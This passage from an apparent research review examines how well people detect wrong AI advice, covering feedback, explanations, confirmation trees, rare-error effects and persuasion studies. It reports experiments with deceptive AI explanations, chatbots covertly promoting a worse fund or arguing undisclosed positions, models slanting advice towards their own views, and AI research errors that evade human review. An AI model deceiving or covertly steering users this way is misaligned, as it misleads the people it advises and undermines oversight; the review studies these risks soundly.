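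Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. They describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The pooled results follow the same pattern, with a g of 0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better.

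People can screen advice to some extent and still show no synergy with the AI. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people had some discrimination (d′) but did worse than the AI. A remedy can also raise accuracy without helping people spot errors, by making them readier to follow a good machine.

### Finding out which answers were wrong

Designers have often shown people the AI's reasons or its confidence to help them screen its advice, but neither made a significant difference in the pooled experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this is because participants rarely had a chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 studies that reported the experiments and found that only ten gave outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after they have decided.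 The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 questions.

They then compared synergy with and without feedback:

| Studies | Results pooled | Synergy (g) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

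When people saw explanations, synergy was clearly negative without feedback and positive with it, though the interval for the positive estimate includes zero. When people saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

The evidence for this is only correlational, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The table compares studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and machines. According to the supplement to Berger and colleagues, only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations. In one of these four, Bansal and colleagues chose material on which the AI was about as accurate as people. When the two are equally accurate, following the AI too often or too rarely does not reduce accuracy, so even a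 weak ability to tell good advice from bad produces synergy. The result might therefore reflect how evenly matched people and machines were.

Berger and his co-authors tried to rule out such explanations by adding the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time. The direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. That makes it less likely that any one of these characteristics explains the result, but unrecorded differences still could.

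They also suggest that their estimate of the benefit may be too low, because most studies average in the early questions, before people have learned anything. In three datasets with results for each question, people learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had useful signals to learn from. Siding with the AI more often improves accuracy in this case, but it changes response bias (c) and not necessarily discrimination.

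People may learn little without feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment without feedback in which an assistant that had argued for the wrong answer on the previous four questions persuaded people 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for an assistant that had been right on all four. Participants had some idea which assistant made more errors, but this did not change how often they gave in. In an earlier experiment with feedback, people did adjust to the assistant's reliability.

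That adjustment concerns the assistant's overall record, so it isn't screening. But feedback can also improve people's own knowledge, which helps them catch individual errors. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people judged which of two texts an AI had written. Those who received feedback were right 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for those who did not. Some people without feedback were consistently wrong, apparently because they never discovered that their strategy was bad.

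Nobody in that experiment received advice, but if people with those accuracies ignored advice on a two-option question, their d′ for the advice would be about 0.78 with feedback and 0.27 without it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, feedback and payment together raised d′ from 0.31 to 1.22, and part of that rise may have come from people's own answers becoming more accurate.

### Explanations, including wrong ones

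An explanation gives people something to check besides the answer. If explanations were visibly worse for wrong answers, people could use the difference to catch errors.

There is little sign so far that explanations help people screen machine advice. Four of the ten datasets also included groups who received some form of explanation, with 1,423 people making 50,390 decisions under 16 conditions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in either d′ or c compared with plain advice. However, the conditions were so varied that the overall result could hide the effect of a useful kind of explanation. In three of them, people saw an explanation without the AI's verdict, and in another the explanation was a heatmap with random colours. But dermatologists who saw which features the AI had detected on a skin lesion, and where, were no more accurate than when they saw only its diagnosis.

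*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a more controlled test, in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Half read an explanation along with the AI's verdict. Independently, half saw two further verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications.

| What people saw | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
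| No explanation | 69.9 per cent | 60.0 per cent | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Explanation | 74.6 per cent | 62.3 per cent | 0.35 | −0.49 |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8 per cent | 58.1 per cent | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7 per cent | 64.2 per cent | 0.30 | −0.51 |

Both additions made people more willing to follow the AI. The small rise in d′ with explanations could easily be due to chance. People who received both additions were right 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for those who received neither. A designer who looked only at accuracy would consider the display a success, but people who received both additions rejected only 35.4 per cent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 43.8 per cent for those who received neither.

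The separate verdicts made a difference only when they agreed. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no guide to its accuracy. Participants did not know this, and it is usually sensible to take agreement as a good sign. But both verdicts came from the same language model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than two people reaching the same conclusion separately.

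When the AI was wrong about a car, its explanation supported the wrong verdict. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared types of explanation in the same situation. Overall, people switched to the AI's answer in about half of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in about a third where it was wrong and they were right, which gives a d′ of about 0.43. Text explanations misled people with no experience of AI in 73.3 per cent of cases, while bar charts most often misled people with experience, at 59.0 per cent. These last two figures are less certain than the overall rates because each covers a small part of the data.

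In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied explanations meant to mislead. Their 1,192 participants rated how likely 20 headlines or trivia statements were to be true, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Adding a reason made deceptive verdicts more persuasive, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Doing well on a test of resisting tempting first answers did not reliably protect people.

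At least one example in the paper is mislabelled. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experimenters scored the item this way, they counted people who learned the right colour as misled.

People found explanations less credible when the reason did not support the verdict. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, since a reader can notice that a fact is irrelevant without knowing whether it is true. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular, which is consistent with better screening. But checking the argument only catches errors that leave a flaw in it, so a coherent explanation built on a false fact would pass.

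Explanations could instead cover when the machine tends to fail. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* recommends that an AI describe the kinds of cases it handles badly, or label its confidence as low, medium or high rather than give a percentage, which people struggle to use. Like doubt expressed in words, such warnings help only if they appear mostly with wrong answers.

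### Asking another person

Most of these remedies still require people to judge advice they have already seen. The hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues tested on the ten datasets, avoids this:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, another person judges the case and breaks the tie.

The researchers calculated how the tree would have performed by combining the AI's answers with every possible pair of people who had worked without AI. The tree was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the extra person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

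The tie-breakers were much more likely than advised people to side with the AI when it was right, doing so in 71 per cent of disagreements. But they rejected its wrong answers in only 47 per cent of disagreements, compared with 80 per cent for advised people. For 1,000 questions, the average rates work out roughly as follows:

| | Person with AI advice | Confirmation tree | Following every AI answer |
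|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 735 | 770 | 770 |
| Wrong AI answers acted on, out of 230 | 126 | 169 | 230 |
| Correct AI answers rejected, out of 770 | 139 | 61 | 0 |

Using the tree means acting on 43 more of the AI's mistakes but accepting 78 more of its correct answers, for a net gain of 35 right decisions. (This is slightly less than 4.45 points because it uses rounded averages.) The tree is better only if acting on a wrong answer does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

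As the AI improves, accuracy becomes a worse guide to how many errors are stopped. Suppose the AI is wrong on only 100 of 10,000 questions, and people disagree with it and settle disagreements at the same rates as before. Advised people would stop about 45 of the 100 errors but reject about 1,780 correct answers. The tree would stop about 27 errors and reject about 780 correct answers. It would raise accuracy from 82 to 91 per cent but let 18 more errors through. If any one of those 18 did more damage than the 1,000 needless rejections the tree avoided, the tree would be the worse choice despite its higher accuracy.

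The tie-breakers, who had no first answer to defend, told right answers from wrong about as well as advised people did. The tree mainly changes the response criterion (c), from about 0.63 for advised people to about −0.31.

An organisation that feared the AI's errors more could keep the separate judgments but change the rule, taking no action whenever the person and the AI disagreed. This would stop all 130 of the AI's wrong answers that the person had not also given, but the 100 that both gave would still get through. It would also hold up 210 cases in which the AI was right.

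Separate judgments help most when people and machines make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because their errors differed and partly cancelled out.

The tree also depends on people knowing something about the subject. It did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 conditions but worse in three, all involving the hotel reviews that people could barely judge. Organisations could reserve their best experts for breaking ties, since most cases never reach that stage. In the calculations, the weakest third of participants scored 17 points higher than with ordinary AI advice when someone from the strongest third broke the ties.

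Nobody in the datasets served as a tie-breaker. Someone who knows that a colleague and an AI disagreed might examine the case more carefully, or guess which answer came from the AI and defer to it.

### Checking the answer elsewhere

People can also look for evidence outside the machine's answer. In the Penn State experiment on false health information, McVerry reports, researchers gave some participants no way to check the chatbot's claims and showed others only an icon warning that the information might be wrong. Other participants had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Some could choose whether to click it, while others had to click it before continuing.

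Nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Trust in the chatbot fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who just saw the warning icon. People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, but that can't explain any drop among those who had to click.

Liao and Sundar conclude in *Chat but Verify* that using the option to verify a chatbot's answers makes people find them less credible. Every answer in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether people would have kept trusting true answers after checking them.

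A reliable check should improve screening because it gives different results for right and wrong answers. Suppose half of a chatbot's users check every answer with a tool that is never wrong and act on the result, while the other half follow 90 per cent of all answers, whether right or wrong. Together they follow 95 per cent of the right answers and 45 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. All of that discrimination comes from the tool, and only the users who don't check follow wrong answers.

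Ordinary searching is much less reliable than that. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One asked which country has the most forest per person, and the chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which tops some lists but is a French territory.

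Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Of the 199 people, 82 opened pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never opened any. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Opening more ordinary web pages was not linked to higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people treated one page that agreed with the chatbot as enough confirmation. They also cite five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to rate misleading news articles as true.

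People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but the tools may not be the reason, because the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. Knowledge of how chatbots work looked more promising. People who knew more were right more often when the chatbot was wrong, and not detectably less often when it was correct. They did not check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

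People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look at other sources and more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

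## Do the findings carry over to an oracle that knows more than its user?

Most advisors in these experiments made frequent errors, often on questions their users could at least attempt. An oracle that knows more than its user would differ from them in four ways. It would usually be right, its errors would be rare, its user would often be unable to check its answers, and its training or its owner might have shaped those answers to persuade. The filtering claim's fourth premise is that people will still catch bad answers when the errors are hard to see. Researchers have mostly studied these differences one at a time, and most of the evidence suggests that each makes screening harder.

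### When the advisor is usually right

People have less reason to check a machine that is seldom wrong. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, for which he had objective scores. Some recruiters worked alone and others received an AI's recommendations. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the three versions of the AI were right about 99, 85 and 75 per cent of the time, and the recruiters knew which version they had. Those with the 75 per cent version did better than those with the 85 per cent version, spent longer on each application and were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically.

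Dell'Acqua's model shows how a better machine can lead to worse decisions. As in the model by Holstein and colleagues, people work out the answer themselves only if that is worth the effort. Suppose a recruiter finds checking worthwhile only when the machine's verdict has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If every verdict has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks them all and makes no mistakes. If the chance is 5 per cent, the recruiter checks none, and 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong. The model assumes that effort always reveals the truth, which is less likely to hold when the machine knows more than its user.

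Employers could pay people to keep checking, but the price rises as errors become rarer. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose checking an answer takes effort that a worker values at £1, and the employer pays only for errors found. To cover that effort, the reward per error must be £10 if one answer in ten is wrong, and £1,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong. Checking takes less effort when people can predict where a machine will fail, because they can concentrate on those answers.

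*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. Users of a very good oracle might therefore keep rejecting some of its answers, and nearly all of those could be correct.

### Rare errors

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search for rare things, such as tumours on scans or weapons in luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between searches where the target appeared about half the time and searches where it was rare, mostly 2 to 5 per cent of the time. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to decide that no target was there (Hedges' g of 1.80, a very large effect). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not detectably change. In some experiments, the share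 of targets people missed rose from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent just because targets became rarer.

When someone screens an oracle's answers, the target is a wrong answer, and reporting no target means accepting the advice. Suppose a reviewer who is used to frequent errors misses 10 per cent of them and rejects 10 per cent of correct answers, which gives a discrimination (d′) of about 2.6. If errors become rare and the reviewer starts to miss 35 per cent of them with the same d′, the share of correct answers rejected falls to about 1.5 per cent. Out of 10,000 answers of which 100 are wrong, 35 errors now get through instead of 10, while the reviewer rejects about 150 correct answers instead of 990. The change is an improvement if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but it is terrible if any of the 25 extra errors is a disaster.

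Caruso and colleagues found no sign that professionals were less affected than novices. The searchers' response shifted more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right, which complicates one of the more promising remedies, payment combined with feedback. That combination helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject a chatbot's faulty answers, but about half of the answers were faulty. An oracle's users would nearly always learn that they had been right to accept the advice, and might become less careful.

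Inattention may be part of the reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute misses of the rarer targets mainly to mind wandering.

The size of the effect is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and few experiments used targets rarer than 1 per cent. The comparison with advice is also imperfect, because an oracle's user may not know what a wrong answer looks like, whereas a searcher knows what a weapon looks like. Better attention might therefore help the user less.

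### Answers the user cannot check

Even experts miss many errors in their own field. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55 per cent of the errors that were off by four points on the rating scale, but only 29 per cent of those off by two. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

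These reviewers had the knowledge to recognise the errors, which an oracle's user may lack.

People and machines may also fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are hard for AI too, so a radiologist's check is not independent of the machine's error.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the opposite worry about AI systems that carry out safety research. Their errors may look so unlike human ones that reviewers do not recognise them. Developers also train such systems on human feedback, which favours work that looks correct to the judges. When the judges cannot tell whether it is correct, training can leave in the errors people are least likely to notice. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and it resembles Armstrong's argument that a search for successful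 plans keeps the ones people won't stop. The paper's argument is still about future systems, and many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse of two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested advice meant to persuade people on a question with a definite right answer. Participants decided how much of 100 units of play money to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units on each payment and 9 per cent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

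For any given payment, one fund is better however the index performs, although the choice looks like a trade-off. Someone who pays in 100 units per period has 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units of each payment invested after both charges if they choose the first fund, and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 if they choose the second. For payments of 66 units or less, the first fund is better.

Of the 300 people who chose without advice, 64 per cent picked the better fund. Another 600 chatted with an AI advisor that ran on GPT-5 mini, a small language model. The researchers had instructed it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, but did not tell the participants. The share who chose the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points, to 87 per cent, when the advisor promoted that fund, and fell by 29.3 points, to 34 per cent, when it promoted the worse one.

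| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral description | 87 per cent | 34 per cent | 0.73 | −0.77 |
| Chatbot, said to come from the participant's bank | 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.90 | −0.83 |
| Another participant | 80 per cent | 49 per cent | 0.82 | −0.44 |
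| Professional financial advisor | 82 per cent | 38 per cent | 0.63 | −0.61 |

A person who ignored all advice and was right 64 per cent of the time would have a d′ of about 0.70. People who talked to the neutral chatbot were therefore hardly better at telling its good advice from its bad than if they had never seen any, but they were much more willing to accept both.

Disclosing the bank's interest did not reduce the chatbot's influence. Participants who saw the disclosure knew that someone playing the bank would earn a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which fund earned it. They had reason to be cautious but could not tell which way the advice was biased, so a more specific warning might have worked better. The human advisors, who all earned a commission for a successful recommendation, were less persuasive than the chatbot, although the comparison with professionals rests on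 only 200 investors.

Being able to choose well alone gave people only limited protection against bad advice. Among participants who had invested more than 66 units per period, 88 per cent picked the better fund without advice, but only about 48 per cent did so when a chatbot promoted the other one. At least 45 per cent of those who would have chosen correctly alone must therefore have switched. Some of those who chose correctly without advice may not have understood why they were right, because the better fund for this group also had the lower percentage fee, and they could have found it by looking only at that. The same chatbots greatly helped people who had invested less. Only 28 per cent of them chose correctly alone, compared with 74 to 86 per cent when a chatbot promoted the better fund.

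### Models that steer advice towards their own opinions

Greubel and colleagues told their chatbot what to promote, but language models also slant advice without being told to. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, and made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked for help with the same questions on behalf of a user who leaned one way or the other.

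When the user leaned against the side the model had picked, 46 per cent of the replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of the replies that argued against the user's position, 85 per cent did not mention that the model had picked a side.

When Pradhan and colleagues assigned the models a side to argue, all six argued it at nearly full strength, even when they had picked the other side themselves. In their advice on public policy, three models largely followed the user's opinion, two usually reached no verdict, and one pushed its own opinion.

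A user can't easily see this slant in a single reply, because every argument in it may be sound. The user could start a new conversation, claim to lean the other way and compare the two replies, but only if they already suspected a problem. Pradhan and colleagues had no human participants and used other language models to score the replies, so their results don't show how far the slant changes anyone's mind. Their questions also have no correct answers. The worry for the filtering claim is that a model could favour a wrong answer to a factual question in the same way, by choosing which true points to include.

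### How far persuasion moves people

AI now does better than very skilled people in conversations set up to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change strangers' opinions on British policy issues. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. In another experiment, professional fundraisers raised donations to Save the Children by about 7 pence out of a £1 bonus, while an AI raised them by 21 pence.

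The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

People did little to filter what they read. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with a change of opinion as accurate ones. These are only correlations, but we would expect a different pattern if people could recognise false claims.

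Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much less influence in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points in another group.

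The covert chatbot raised the topic in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. When the chatbot did raise the topic, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who encountered the argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation, so how rarely the topic came up only partly explains the covert chatbot's weaker effect.

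These results are reassuring about secret campaigns on topics that users seldom raise, but less so about an oracle, whose users ask about the decisions they are going to make. In a test closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly favoured it. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments on basic income and nearly half that of the open conversation. A shift of about 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

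Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Such suspicion might eventually drive people away from a slanted oracle, but it doesn't help them identify which of its answers are wrong.

### The best case for human filtering

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. It takes a while to work out by hand which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Mathematical proofs are the extreme case. If an oracle writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, however intelligent or persuasive the oracle is. Mathematicians can then rely on the result even if they could never have found the proof themselves.

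When a computer checks a proof, though, people only have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Computer-checked proofs are a good reason to ask an oracle for answers that a machine can verify, but they are not evidence that readers would spot a flawed proof. Many questions about medicine, money or politics can't be checked this way. Even an easy check only protects people if they do it. Greubel's investors could have compared the two funds with a few lines of arithmetic, but most of those who received bad advice still chose the worse one.

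Real users can also wait before deciding, and because persuasion fades, they may escape most of the influence of a bad argument. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the influence of good arguments probably fades too, so waiting may make people less ready to follow advice without making them better at judging it. Waiting also doesn't help a patient who needs treatment today.

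Users can also consult other people. The confirmation tree suggests that this can raise accuracy, but not that it stops more of an AI's errors. Extra people and extra time have been less helpful against rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Neither having two people search together nor forcing slower responses helped. Only mixing in short periods with frequent targets and feedback did, and it also increased false alarms. An organisation could similarly plant known errors among an oracle's answers to keep reviewers alert, but only the kinds of error that its own staff understand.

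A small trial gives users evidence that doesn't come from the oracle. A hospital can test a drug the oracle recommends on 100 patients before giving it to 100,000, and will probably discover any common side effect that appears quickly. But if the drug kills one patient in 1,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it will kill none of the 100. Trials also miss harms that take years to appear, and they can't test an action that people can take only once.

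Some answers remain hard to judge even after people have acted on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that recommends a research project. If its users fund only that project, they have nothing to compare the results with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project, which allows a comparison but doubles the number of projects to pay for.

One fair objection is that laboratory stakes are low. In the fund experiment, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, so many people may not have thought the arithmetic worth doing. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards make people less likely to miss rare targets, and people might well examine an oracle's advice more closely if their savings or their health depended on it.

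Higher stakes help only if closer attention would reveal the error, and even then people may miss it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also tend to miss rare targets, and calls the problem stubborn. High stakes can also make people want to share responsibility, as they may have done for the game-show contestants.

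Experiments may overstate how well people screen advice, as well as understate it. Planted errors are usually frequent, and participants know they are being studied. Experimenters also need to know the right answer to score a response, so they can't plant an error that nobody could recognise. They can imitate an oracle's advantage by asking participants about subjects they know little about, as in the film experiments. But the people in charge of a real oracle might be leading experts who still knew less than it did, and an experimenter would have trouble writing an answer key to test them.
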